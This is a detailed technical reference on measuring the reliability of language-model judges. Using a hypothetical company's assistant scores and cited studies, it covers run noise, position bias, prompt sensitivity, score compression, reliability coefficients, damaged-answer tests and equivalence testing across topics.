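Turning sampling off doesn't seem to have made the judges better. Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that it makes judges worse, but the losses of 0.2 to 0.7 points are no larger than the SD between single runs. Taking the majority of three sampled runs improved all three judges, by 1.2 to 2.5 points. G-Eval, a judging method from 2023, made similar use of the variation by combining 20 scores from GPT-4 at temperature 1 into one.

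### How many repeats are enough

For independent runs, the 95% margin of error from run noise is

margin = 1.96 × run SD / √(number of answers × runs per answer)

With a run SD of 0.60, estimating a single answer's score to within ±0.3 takes (1.96 × 0.60/0.3)² = 15.4 runs, which rounds up to 16. Averages over many answers need far fewer runs.

| Runs per answer | One answer | Average of 20 answers on a topic | Average of all 200 answers |
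|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±1.18 | ±0.26 | ±0.08 |
| 3 | ±0.68 | ±0.15 | ±0.05 |
| 5 | ±0.53 | ±0.12 | ±0.04 |
| 16 | ±0.29 | ±0.07 | ±0.02 |

One run per answer would therefore have been enough for the average of 8.6, but the company would still have needed some repeat runs to learn that the run SD was 0.60. A pilot with 30 answers and five runs each would estimate that SD to within about 0.08. The margins in the table don't cover error from the choice of questions or from any leniency in the judge.

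The engineer at the company wanted to know whether a drop from 8.6 to 8.3 next month would mean the assistant had got worse. If the judge scores both sets of 200 answers once, the margin for the difference is √2 × 0.083, or about ±0.12, so run noise is unlikely to explain a drop of 0.3. But the new assistant could have produced a weaker set of answers by chance, or the provider could have changed the judge model between the two months.

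Single scores need more care when a decision depends on them. Suppose the company blocks every answer that scores below 8. An answer with the probabilities in the temperature example would usually pass, but it would fail in one run in ten. The company could rerun the judge on every answer that scored within a point or so of the limit, on either side, and use the average score. This would be fairer than rerunning it only on the answers that failed, which would give bad answers extra chances to pass.

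For pairwise verdicts, a majority vote replaces the average. *The Coin Flip Judge?* used the majority of all 50 trials as a reference and checked how often fewer trials gave the same result. One trial matched it 86.6% of the time, 3 trials about 90% and 11 trials 95%. On the 15 tasks with the highest flip rates, reaching 90% agreement took 15 trials, and even 50 were not enough for 95%. When a judge is that evenly split, calling the result a tie may be more sensible than running more trials.

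### Swapping the order of two answers

The order of answers can't affect the company's 8.6, because its judge sees one answer at a time. Order would matter if the company compared its old and new assistants by showing the judge an answer from each.

To test for position bias, an evaluator shows the judge the same two answers in both orders. The judge is consistent if it picks the same answer both times, but if it picks whichever answer comes first, its verdict depended on the order. A judge that guessed at random would reverse its choice on half of all pairs, so a reversal rate near 50% is very bad.

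Zarei and colleagues had four models summarise 200 *Guardian* science articles, all to about the same length, and four judges compare the summaries in pairs. When the judges had to pick a winner, swapping the order of the two summaries reversed between 24% and 53% of the results, depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt. Run noise explains little of this for GPT-4o-mini. With the summaries placed before the article, GPT-4o-mini changed only 1.6% of its verdicts when the same prompt was repeated, but swapping the summaries reversed 46% of the results.

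In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. When the article came first, DeepSeek-V3.1 picked whichever summary came first in both orders for 52% of the pairs, and whichever came second for only 1%. When the article came last, those figures were 7% and 26%. Whether a judge prefers the first answer may therefore depend on the prompt.

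Two of the judges in the experiment by Norman and colleagues had very high repeatability but clear position bias, measured as how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50%. Qwen 3 8B had an alpha of 0.992 between identical runs and a position bias of 19 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an alpha of 0.988 and a bias of 12.5 points. A judge that always picked the first answer would get a perfect alpha, so test-retest figures alone can't rule out position bias.

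*The Coin Flip Judge?* also reports that GPT-4o-mini preferred the first answer on 72% of tasks. But the paper uses the letter A both for the first answer shown and for the answer GPT-4o-mini wrote, so this figure may partly reflect the model's preference for its own answers.

Soumik, in contrast, found a position bias of at most 0.04 in five judges, on a scale where 1 means always picking the first answer, and calls it negligible. One of these judges was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which did much worse in the other experiment. The two tests are quite different. Soumik used two identical answers and allowed a tie, so a judge only had to detect that the texts were the same, and then it had no reason to pick either one. Norman and colleagues used real pairs of different answers, and Zarei and colleagues used similar summaries and, in their main test, didn't allow ties.

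Soumik's measure can also miss some order effects because it subtracts the share of verdicts for the second answer from the share for the first. A judge that wrongly favours the first answer on some questions and the second on others can score zero, even if swapping the answers would change many verdicts. Soumik also distinguishes position bias from sensitivity to order. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, a procedure that declared a tie whenever the verdict changed with the order produced ties on 32.8% of real MT-Bench pairs.

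Judges probably also change more verdicts when the answers are harder to tell apart. In the experiment by Norman and colleagues, swapping the answers changed an average of 10% of verdicts on MT-Bench and 17% on the harder JudgeBench. But the same pair can be harder for some judges than for others. The rate for Llama 3.3 70B rose from 8% on MT-Bench to 25% on JudgeBench, while the rate for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were much better at finding the correct answer on JudgeBench, fell from about 4% to 2%.

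In the experiment by Zarei and colleagues, the pairs that judges reversed were hardly more similar in wording than the pairs they judged consistently. But nearly all the summaries were close to paraphrases of each other, so similarity varied little from pair to pair.

The usual remedy is to show the judge each pair in both orders and count a disagreement as a tie. In Soumik's tests this raised agreement with people on MT-Bench by 0.7 to 4.7 percentage points. On LLMBar, a set of pairs in which one answer is clearly better but the other looks attractive, it lowered agreement with the correct verdicts for all five judges, by up to 11 points, because it turned many correct verdicts into ties.

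Allowing the judge to declare a tie does not fully solve the problem either. When Zarei and colleagues added this option to their ordinary prompt, results depended on order more often in six of eight settings, because judges would declare a tie in one order and pick a winner in the other. They then had the judge analyze each summary separately before comparing the summaries on four criteria, with ties allowed. This reduced order disagreement by 44–65% compared with using the same criteria without analyses or ties, largely because judges picked a winner less often. They declared a tie in both orders for more than half of the comparisons and picked the same winner in both orders for only 9–29%.

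### Rewording the prompt

Changes in wording can affect single scores as well as pairwise verdicts, so this test does apply to the company's 8.6. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, tested seven judges at temperature 0 with very small changes to the prompt. One version had typos in five important words, one had three extra line breaks, and one replaced five verbs or adjectives with synonyms.

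To separate the effect of the prompt from the quality of the answers, they used a model from educational testing:

P(score of at least k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − βₖ)))

θ is the quality of an answer, which the model estimates from all the answer's scores. The threshold βₖ is the quality at which an answer has an even chance of scoring k or more, and α is how sharply the scores separate better answers from worse ones. Each version of the prompt has its own α and thresholds, but θ is the same for all of them. If a synonym in the prompt makes the judge stricter, the thresholds rise and θ doesn't change.

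Choi and colleagues then looked at how widely θ varies among answers with the same score, and how much this spread changes between versions of the prompt. They accept a change of up to 10%, calculated as the SD across versions divided by the average. They also require the estimates of θ to have a reliability coefficient of at least 0.7.

No judge met both conditions on every criterion. For summaries, GPT-4o met them on relevance, factual consistency and fluency, with changes of 5–6%, but its figure for coherence was 29%. GPT-4o-mini's figures were 4% for relevance and 92% for factual consistency, so a judge can be robust on one criterion and fragile on another. These percentages don't show how many points an average score would move, so the company can't use them to put a margin on its 8.6.

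More detailed instructions generally reduced the sensitivity. For GPT-4o's ratings of how natural a chatbot's replies sounded, sensitivity fell from 28% to 10%, and to 1% when the prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning. But adding that request to the detailed prompt made GPT-4o-mini more sensitive on all five criteria in that test, so a company that adds it should test the new prompt.

A test of a prompt's wording also needs repeat runs of the same prompt, to show how many verdicts change anyway. Zarei and colleagues compared two prompts that differed only in whether they offered a tie. Even among comparisons where the judge picked a winner under both prompts, it picked a different winner in 10–24%. For GPT-4o-mini, with the summaries first, the figure was 24%, compared with about 2% between identical runs, so nearly all of the change came from the prompt. For GPT-OSS-120b it was 17%,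 but identical runs differed in 12–15% of verdicts, so most of the change was variation between runs.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* reduced this problem by running each of two prompts 20 times on ten tasks. The majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. One prompt also added step-by-step instructions, so the prompts differed by more than a synonym or a line break.

The company could write three more versions of its prompt that mean the same thing and score all 200 answers once with each, which takes 600 calls. Suppose the averages for the four versions are 8.6, 8.5, 8.3 and 8.7. Noise between runs would by itself give these averages an SD of about 0.04, but their SD is 0.17, so the wording affects the scores. More runs with the original prompt would not reveal this. The company could publish the average over all four versions, 8.5, and the range. If it keeps the original prompt, it should publish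 the exact text and use it unchanged next month.

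## Checking whether the judge uses enough of the scale

If the company's judge gave every answer an 8, every standard deviation in the report would be 0, and all ten topics would get the same average, whatever the assistant had written. A judge that uses only 8 and 9 is not much better. Its standard deviation is at most 0.5, which occurs when half the scores are 8s and half are 9s.

For scores between a lowest value a and a highest value b, with an average of m,

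largest possible SD = √((b − m)(m − a))

On a scale from 1 to 10, ratings that average 8.6 can have an SD of up to 3.3, and ratings that average 9.8 can have an SD of up to 1.3. If a judge averages 8.6 using only 8s and 9s, its SD can't exceed 0.49. Suppose the assistant's cooking answers deserve a 9 and its tax answers a 5, but this judge gives them a 9 and an 8. The four-point gap shrinks to one point, and the assistant looks consistent across topics.

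A low SD can therefore come from good, even answers or from a judge that hardly distinguishes them. Take two judges that score the same answers:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Variance from differences between answers | 0.04 | 2.25 |
| Error variance | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| SD of the scores | 0.28 | 1.58 |
| Reliability coefficient | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Judge B is the better instrument, even though its errors are typically 0.5 points compared with 0.2 for Judge A. It has the larger SD because it puts the answers much further apart, so its errors matter less. If the scores roughly follow bell curves, Judge A puts two randomly chosen answers in the right order 75% of the time and Judge B 90%, where guessing would get 50%. The right order here is the order of the judge's own averages over many runs, which may not match the answers' actual quality.

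A large SD doesn't guarantee high reliability either. Multiplying all of Judge A's scores by ten would raise their SD to 2.8 but leave their reliability at 0.5.

### Scores near the top

Score compression occurs when a judge uses only a narrow part of the scale, usually near the top. The extreme case is a ceiling effect, in which answers of different quality all get the highest score because the scale goes no higher.

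In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) tested 12 judges on 5,000 prompts, each with two answers, one of which GPT-4 had preferred. The judges scored every answer by itself, ten times, on scales from 1 to 5 and from 1 to 10. The scores varied from run to run and clustered near the top. On the ten-point scale, preferred answers often averaged above 8, and two of the steadiest judges gave even the rejected answers an average between 7 and 8. Girrbach and colleagues suggest that most answers look good when a judge has nothing to compare them with.

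Clustered scores produce many ties. These are the results for one of the better judges and one of the worst:

| Judge and scale | Preferred answer higher | Tie | Preferred answer lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, 1–5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| Llama 70B, 1–10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1–5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1–10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

The ten-point scale reduced ties for both judges. Among the pairs that were no longer tied, Llama ordered most correctly, but InternLM ordered only about half correctly, so the extra points added hardly any information to InternLM's ratings.

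Newer judges also favour the top score. *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5-mini gave 5 out of 5 in 78.9% of 2,284 evaluations. Many of the questions were maths or science problems with a definite solution, so full marks were often correct. But when two correct answers both get 5, the scores don't show which is better explained.

Judges can also compress the scale by pulling scores towards the middle. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, judges marked essays from a Brazilian exam on a scale from 0 to 1000. Their scores averaged 62 points above the human score for the weakest fifth of essays and 216 points below it for the strongest fifth. Errors in the human scores may explain part of this, because the top fifth will include some essays that the human raters marked too generously.

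### Choosing a judge for its low SD

DeepSurvey is an AI system that writes surveys of scientific literature. To choose a judge for comparing it with rival systems, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSurvey*, tested four: a GPT model and Xiaomi's MiMo, each with and without an instruction to explain its scores. Each judge scored the same surveys several times. MiMo without explanations had the lowest SD, 0.020 points, followed by GPT without explanations at 0.023. Asking for explanations raised the SD to 0.077 for MiMo and 0.041 for GPT. The team chose MiMo without explanations because it was the steadiest, and is open and cheap to run.

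DeepSurvey scored 8.34 out of 10 and the best rival 8.07, a gap more than ten times the SD, so run noise is a poor explanation for it. Yang, Ma and colleagues also argue that the judge's stability ensures that differences between systems reflect real quality. Stability can't ensure that, because a steady preference for long surveys would also produce steady differences. A judge that gave every survey an 8 would also have been selected, because its SD would be 0.

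They also report the SD as 0.244% of the average score, well below a 5% threshold. A lenient judge looks better on this measure, because the same SD is a smaller percentage of a higher average. Comparing the SD between runs with the SD between surveys would be more informative.

The same paper describes an older method for evaluating such surveys, in which a judge rates coverage, structure and relevance from 1 to 5. Both DeepSurvey and an earlier system, AutoSurvey, got 5 on all three, so the scores have an SD of 0. Yang, Ma and colleagues rejected the method because it couldn't distinguish the systems. Under their own method, five systems scored between 5.69 and 8.34, so their judge uses more of the scale. They also checked the judge's scores against human experts, which is better evidence for the judge than its low SD.

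### How the answers change the coefficient

A reliability coefficient is more informative than an SD, but it depends on the answers being rated as well as on the judge. Zhu shows how much the answers can change the coefficient.

Zhu constructed 210 short answers to 15 science questions. Each question had a checklist of ten statements, and each answer contained a random selection of them. Where a statement was missing, the answer often had a similar sentence that didn't satisfy the checklist. Having built the answers, Zhu knew the correct verdict on every statement. One answer about refrigerators contained five of the ten statements. The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, credited it with those five and a sixth, about an expansion valve, that the answer never mentioned.

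The judge returned usable verdicts for 180 answers, and 4.72% of these verdicts were wrong. Zhu then calculated KR-20, the Kuder–Richardson coefficient, a reliability coefficient for tests made of yes-or-no items:

KR-20 = K/(K − 1) × (1 − sum of p(1 − p) / variance of the totals)

K is the number of items, here ten, and p is the share of answers that satisfy an item. KR-20 is high if answers that satisfy one item tend to satisfy the others too. It was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones. A perfect judge would therefore have got almost the same coefficient, so the low value is not evidence of a bad judge. It was low because whether an answer contained one statement was only weakly related to whether it contained the others.

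The near-exact match was partly luck. If the same number of errors had been spread at random, KR-20 would have averaged 0.47. The judge's errors clustered in certain answers and questions, which made the items look more consistent and raised KR-20 to 0.52.

Zhu also varied how much the simulated answers differed in quality. With a spread of 0, every answer had the same 50% chance of containing each statement. With a spread of 0.8, that chance ranged from 10% for the worst answers to 90% for the best.

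| Spread of the answers | No errors | 4.72% errors | 10% errors | 20% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| 0.4 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 0.6 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.46 |

At the real judge's error rate, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on the answers being rated. A judge with a 20% error rate could get a slightly higher KR-20 than one with a 10% error rate if the answers it rated were more varied.

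This effect is called range restriction. A set of similar answers gives a low coefficient even if the judge is accurate. If a company's assistant improves until nearly all its answers are good, the judge's reliability will fall even though the judge hasn't changed. Adding very different answers raises the coefficient. The company's judge has a reliability of 0.70 on the 200 real answers. If the company added 20 answers of gibberish, and the judge gave them all about 1 with the usual run noise, the coefficient would rise to 0.94, but the judge would be no better at telling the real answers apart.

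Mixing easy and hard tasks can have a similar effect. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), six models and twelve people rated items from six benchmarks. The reliability of the six models' average score was 0.94 on all items together, but only 0.63 on MT-Bench and 0.57 on summaries. Range restriction can't fully explain these low figures, because the reliability of the human average was 0.90 and 0.93 on the same two benchmarks. Averaging over more raters does raise reliability, but twelve such models would still reach only about 0.77 on MT-Bench.

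Zhu recommends reporting any reliability coefficient together with the spread of the correct scores and the coefficient those scores would get. The company doesn't know the correct scores for its 200 answers, but it can at least publish the SD between answers, which is 0.98.

### Coefficients for pass marks

The same problem affects statistics meant for pass-or-fail decisions. The dependability index, from generalizability theory, is the share of the scores' average squared distance from the pass mark that isn't measurement error. Livingston–Lewis accuracy estimates how often an answer's pass-or-fail result on these ten items matches the result it would get on a much longer checklist of the same kind. Zhu's results show that neither statistic is the percentage of correct decisions, although both look like it.

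| Pass mark (items out of 10) | Judge's decisions that were correct | Dependability index: judge | Dependability index: error-free | Livingston–Lewis: judge | Livingston–Lewis: error-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96% | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 93% | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| 6 | 90% | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 7 | 92% | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

A scorer that never makes a mistake gets only 0.54 to 0.68 on the index and 0.75 to 0.85 on the other measure, because both count as error the possibility that a different checklist might have led to a different result. That can be useful when designing a checklist. But a company that blocks answers below a certain score wants to know how often it blocks the ones it should, and to measure that it needs answers whose correct result it knows.

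### Looking at the scores

A histogram takes a few minutes and needs no new scores. The company should plot the single scores, because averages over three runs include values such as 8.33 and can hide how few numbers the judge actually used. Suppose its 600 scores look like this:

| Score | 1–4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of scores | 0 | 10 | 20 | 60 | 131 | 268 | 111 |

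The judge used six of the ten values, and 85% of the scores are 8, 9 or 10. Two scores picked at random are equal 29% of the time.

Counting the different scores a judge gives can reveal a problem that the SD doesn't show. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), 26 models graded answers to a Thai bar exam from 0 to 10 in half-point steps. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave each of 15 answers either 3.5 or 7.5, so it was in effect marking pass or fail, even though its SD of about 2 points seemed adequate and its written explanations were coherent legal analyses.

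The company's histogram doesn't show whether the judge is compressing the scores or the assistant is simply good. To find out, the company has to give the judge some answers that are definitely worse.

### Scoring damaged answers

For this test, the company makes copies of some answers, damages them in a known way and checks whether their scores fall. *MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that automates this. The tool can insert a factual error or an unsupported claim, delete the last part of an answer, remove something the question required, break a required format, or replace the answer with a needless refusal. It can also leave the answer unchanged and add to the question a requirement that the answer doesn't meet. A separate model checks that each change makes the answer worse.

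On MT-Bench, the steadiest of three judges did worst:

| Judge | Verdicts that changed on identical repeats | Damaged items that scored lower |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.1–0.5% | 47–53% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.3–3.2% | 63–65% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 4.0–5.3% | 65–69% |

Any fall in the score counted as noticing the damage, so random variation between runs may have slightly helped the two less steady judges. The results also depended on the type of damage. DeepSeek-V4-Flash missed every broken format in one test but was much better at noticing unmet requirements. Which model had damaged the answers also affected the results, so a company comparing two judges should give both the same damaged copies.

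Cruder damage to answers can show that a judge with a large SD still barely distinguishes real answers from damaged ones. In *Overview of the Sensemaking Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 Lab* (2025), the organisers shuffled the words of some answers or swapped in unrelated material. Average scores from Gemma 3 27B fell from 82.9 to 32.9 out of 100, but those from Mistral 7B fell only from 62.5 to 55.4. Mistral's SD was 48 before the damage and 50 after it, almost the largest possible for those averages, so nearly all its scores must have been close to 0 or 100.

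The company could copy three answers from each topic, put a factual error in 15 of the copies and delete the ending of the other 15. A person who knows the topic should confirm that every copy is worse than its original. The originals already have three scores each, so the test needs only 90 new calls. With a run SD of 0.60, the average drop for each kind of damage would have a margin of about ±0.25 from run noise. If the factual errors lower the average score by 2.5 points and the missing endings lower it by 0.1, the judge's scores reflect mistakes but hardly reflect incompleteness. The company should leave the damaged copies out of the published average and out of the reliability coefficient, which they would inflate.

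### Getting more information from the scale

**Anchored scales** describe what each score means. The example prompt near the start of this reference defines 1, 5 and 10, but most of the company's scores are between 7 and 10. Descriptions of 7, 8 and 9 would give the judge a basis for choosing between them. Defining only the top score can worsen the clustering at the top of the scale. When Kim and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to give the maximum to any fully correct or excellent answer, scores on different number ranges agreed better, largely because the judge used the maximum more often.

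Anchors take time to write and test, and detailed rubrics don't always improve accuracy. A new scale also makes results hard to compare with older ones. On one set of difficult prompts, changing the range from 0–5 to 0–10 for the same answers lowered GPT-5-mini's average from 97.4% to 93.3% of the maximum. The best range also varies between benchmarks. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, judges agreed best with people on a 0–5 scale overall, but on a 0–10 scale for MT-Bench.

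**Probability-weighted scores** use the probabilities that the judge assigns to all the possible scores:

weighted score = sum of (each score × its probability)

In the earlier temperature example, the judge gave a probability of 10% to a 7, 50% to an 8 and 40% to a 9, so the weighted score is 8.3. If the probabilities for another answer were 30%, 60% and 10%, its weighted score would be 7.8. An ordinary judge at temperature 0 would give both answers an 8, because that is the most likely score for each. *TrustJudge* (2025) makes the same argument mathematically.

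Girrbach and colleagues compared this method with two others. The first uses the probability the judge assigns to "yes" when asked whether the answer is good. The second uses a probe, a small classifier trained to predict quality from the judge's internal activations. The table shows how often each method scored the preferred answer higher, averaged over ten benchmarks, with ties in the ordinary scores broken at random.

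| Judge | Ordinary 1–10 score | Probability-weighted | Probability of "yes" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selene-1 70B | 78% | 82% | 74% | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 80% | 75% | not tested |
| Phi-4 | 74% | 80% | 76% | 79–80% |
| Qwen3 14B | 74% | 64% | 78% | 78% |
| Prometheus 7B | 66% | 0% | 7% | 73% |

Weighting helped three judges and hurt Qwen3. Prometheus, a model trained specifically for judging, didn't follow the new prompts at all. For the three judges that improved, weighted scores correlated with reference ratings about as well as ordinary scores did, so weighting mainly helped separate close answers.

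Weighting requires access to token probabilities, which not every provider offers, and a probe requires the model's weights and training examples. Asking the judge for an explanation before the score also reduces the benefit of weighting. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that after step-by-step reasoning, judges often put nearly all the probability on one score. Weighted scores can still bunch together. Girrbach and colleagues point out that they can be rescaled freely, but stretching them enlarges the errors as much as the differences between scores.

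**Pairwise comparison** can detect differences too small to change a score, but it can also detect differences that don't matter. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026), a test of judges that handle images as well as text, included harmless changes that left two answers equally good. Judges comparing the answers directly still tended to pick one, while judges scoring them separately were the most robust. The company would need 400 calls to compare this month's assistant with next month's on all 200 questions in both orders, and it would still have no new figure to compare with its 8.6.

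## Comparing topics

The company called its assistant "consistent across topics" because the ten topic averages have an SD of only 0.29. The assistant may be about equally good on all ten topics, but averages this close can also come from score compression, or from a judge that is more lenient on the topics where the assistant is weaker. Leniency is how far a judge's scores lie above a reference, such as an expert's ratings.

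| Topic | Quality of the answers | Judge's leniency | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Tax | 6 | +3 | 9 |

Neither repeat runs nor more questions would reveal this. The company would have to ask someone who knows tax to rate the same answers.

### How little ten averages show about the spread

Even if the judge is accurate, ten topics are a small sample. If topic averages roughly follow a bell curve, the 95% interval for their SD runs

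from SD × √((n − 1)/χ²upper) to SD × √((n − 1)/χ²lower)

Here n is the number of topics. For ten topics, the two chi-squared values are 19.0 and 2.70, so the interval for the company's SD (0.294 before rounding) runs from about 0.20 to 0.54. If the same SD came from 30 topics, the interval would still run from 0.23 to 0.40.

The interval includes 0.22, the SD that questions and run noise produce by themselves, so the topics may not differ at all. But the company's data also fit the upper end of the interval, 0.54. Removing that noise from 0.54 leaves an SD of 0.49 between topics, and the best and worst of ten topics would then typically be 1.5 points apart.

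The SD can also hide a single bad topic. If nine topics average 8.7 and the tenth averages 7.8, the SD is 0.28.

### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

The company could run an analysis of variance, the usual test for differences between several averages. This test divides the variance of the topic averages by the variance that questions and runs alone would produce. Here the ratio is 0.0865/0.0465 = 1.86. If all topics were equal, chance would produce a ratio at least this large about 6% of the time. The usual threshold is 5%, so the company could report that it found no significant difference between topics.

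Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) point out in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* that a result like this means only that the test found no convincing sign of a difference. The difference may be negligible, or the sample may be too small to detect it. A company that wants to find no difference can therefore improve its chances by asking fewer questions.

An equivalence test starts from the assumption that two topics differ by enough to matter, and the data must show otherwise. The company first chooses a margin, the smallest difference that would matter, say 0.5 points. It then tests whether the true difference between the topics could be +0.5 or more, and whether it could be −0.5 or less. If both possibilities are rejected, the topics are equivalent for practical purposes. The company can reach the same decision by checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely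 between −0.5 and +0.5.

Suppose cooking averages 8.5 and tax 8.3, with three runs per answer. The result depends on the number of questions:

| Questions per topic | Difference | 90% interval | Significant difference? | Equivalent within 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2 | −0.30 to 0.70 | no | no |
| 100 | 0.2 | −0.02 to 0.42 | no | yes |
| 200 | 0.2 | 0.04 to 0.36 | yes | yes |

The data are inconclusive with 20 questions, and with 200 they show a difference that is real but too small to matter. The company's own design could not have passed even if the two averages had been identical, because the interval would have extended just past 0.5 on both sides.

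To claim that all ten topics are equivalent, the company would need every pair to pass the equivalence test, including the highest-rated and lowest-rated topics. Ten averages with an SD of 0.29 typically span about 0.9 points, so that pair would fail with a margin of 0.5.

There is no standard margin for judges' scores. Tomek and colleagues suggest asking what the smallest result that would change a decision is. The company could ask how much worse the tax answers would have to be before it stopped offering tax advice. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends setting the margin in advance, because a company that has already seen a gap of 0.9 could decide that only gaps above 1.5 matter.

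An equivalence test compares scores, so it can't detect leniency that varies by topic. With enough questions, the two 9s in the first table would easily pass the test.

### Leniency where answers are weak

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) provides a real example of this in university mathematics. Five models wrote proofs for 272 problems in ten fields. Experts and seven language-model judges graded the proofs from 0 to 1.

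Proof quality varied a lot by field. By the experts' grades, Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed every problem on differential equations but only 27.3% of those in combinatorics, where DeepSeek-Prover-V2 passed 9.1%. The judges Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 2.5 Max scored the combinatorics proofs 0.36 and 0.30 higher than the experts. In complex analysis, where the proofs were mostly good, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 scored about 0.15 lower than the experts. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that experts accept routine steps without a full derivation, but these judges don't.

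A judge can be more lenient in combinatorics without being worse at combinatorics, because topics with weaker proofs have more mistakes to miss. If it misses the same share of mistakes in every topic, it will make topics look more alike than they are. GPT-5.2 Pro, the judge that matched the experts most closely overall, passed 38% of the proofs that the experts had failed. Suppose a judge does that in every topic and also passes every good proof. It would pass 94% of proofs in a topic where 90% are good, and 57% in a topic where 30% are good. The gap between the topics would shrink from 60 points to 37. Llama 4 Maverick passed 75% of the failed proofs, and at that rate the gap would be only 15 points.

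The largest gap between judge and experts comes from a law exam. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had three models take the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which rules on disputes over public contracts. The official committee and GPT-4o each graded the models' written judgments out of 100, with GPT-4o using criteria from the committee's documents.

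| Judgment written by | Committee | GPT-4o as judge | Leniency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | +51 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | +60 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 | +77 |

The judge's scores have an SD of 2.5, while the committee's have an SD of 15. Most of the disagreement was about substance. For the use of legal provisions, the committee gave all three models 0 out of 30 and the judge gave all three 28. Anyone who saw only the judge's scores would have called the three models consistently good. However, these are only three answers and GPT-4o is an old judge, so they provide little evidence about today's judges.

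Telling the judge what a correct answer contains can reduce the leniency. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) had six judges grade proofs for competition problems, most of them weak proofs, from 0 to 7. The judges' scores were 1.7 points too high on average when they saw only the problem and the proof, and 0.2 points too high when they also had a marking scheme for each problem. Even with the marking scheme, GPT-4o's scores were a full point too high. The company could give its judge a short list of the facts that each tax answer needs.

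Judges can also grade mathematics well. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), an automatic grader scored proofs by 14 models, and the models' average grades correlated with human grades at 0.96 on basic problems and 0.93 on advanced ones. But all 14 models answered the same problems, and adding the same amount to every model's grade would not change the correlation. The company is comparing topics, each with its own questions, so a high correlation across models would not show that its average for tax is right.

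### Agreement with people by subject

A judge can also give almost identical scores each time it rates an answer, whatever the subject, but agree with people in only some subjects. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, GPT-2, a very small model from 2019, answered 100 questions in five subjects, three times each. Nine people scored each of the 300 answers from 0 to 100. Two small judges, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, scored every answer three times with the same rubric.

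LLaMA gave 97.3% of the answers the same score all three times, and Qwen 92.3%. The SD of an answer's three scores averaged 0.277 points for LLaMA and 0.395 for Qwen, on a scale of 100 points. (The paper divides by the number of runs; dividing by one less, as is usual, would give 0.34 and 0.48.) But LLaMA's scores were on average 23 points above the human ones and Qwen's 9.5 points above. Over all subjects, the correlation with human scores was only 0.275 for LLaMA and 0.340 for Qwen. By subject, it ranged from 0.026 to 0.678:

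| Subject | LLaMA: correlation | LLaMA: average error | Qwen: correlation | Qwen: average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 0.592 | 25.8 | 0.678 | 19.5 |
| Instruction following | 0.462 | 24.6 | 0.154 | 16.4 |
| Mathematics | 0.026 | 36.0 | 0.506 | 17.3 |
| Reasoning | 0.076 | 25.5 | 0.130 | 18.3 |
| Writing | 0.156 | 26.6 | 0.132 | 21.7 |

LLaMA's maths scores barely correlated with the human ones, while Qwen did fairly well on the same answers, so a company can't assume that the subjects where one judge fails will be hard for another. The average error, the typical distance from the human score in points, can also lead to a different conclusion from the correlation. Qwen came closest to the human scores on instruction following, but was poor at telling the better answers from the worse ones there.

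Each subject has only 60 answers, three to each of 20 questions. If the answers were independent, the 95% interval would run from about −0.23 to 0.28 for LLaMA's 0.026 in mathematics, and from about 0.40 to 0.73 for its 0.592 in factual knowledge. The real intervals are wider because answers to the same question tend to be similar. Small differences, such as that between 0.076 and 0.156, could easily be due to chance.

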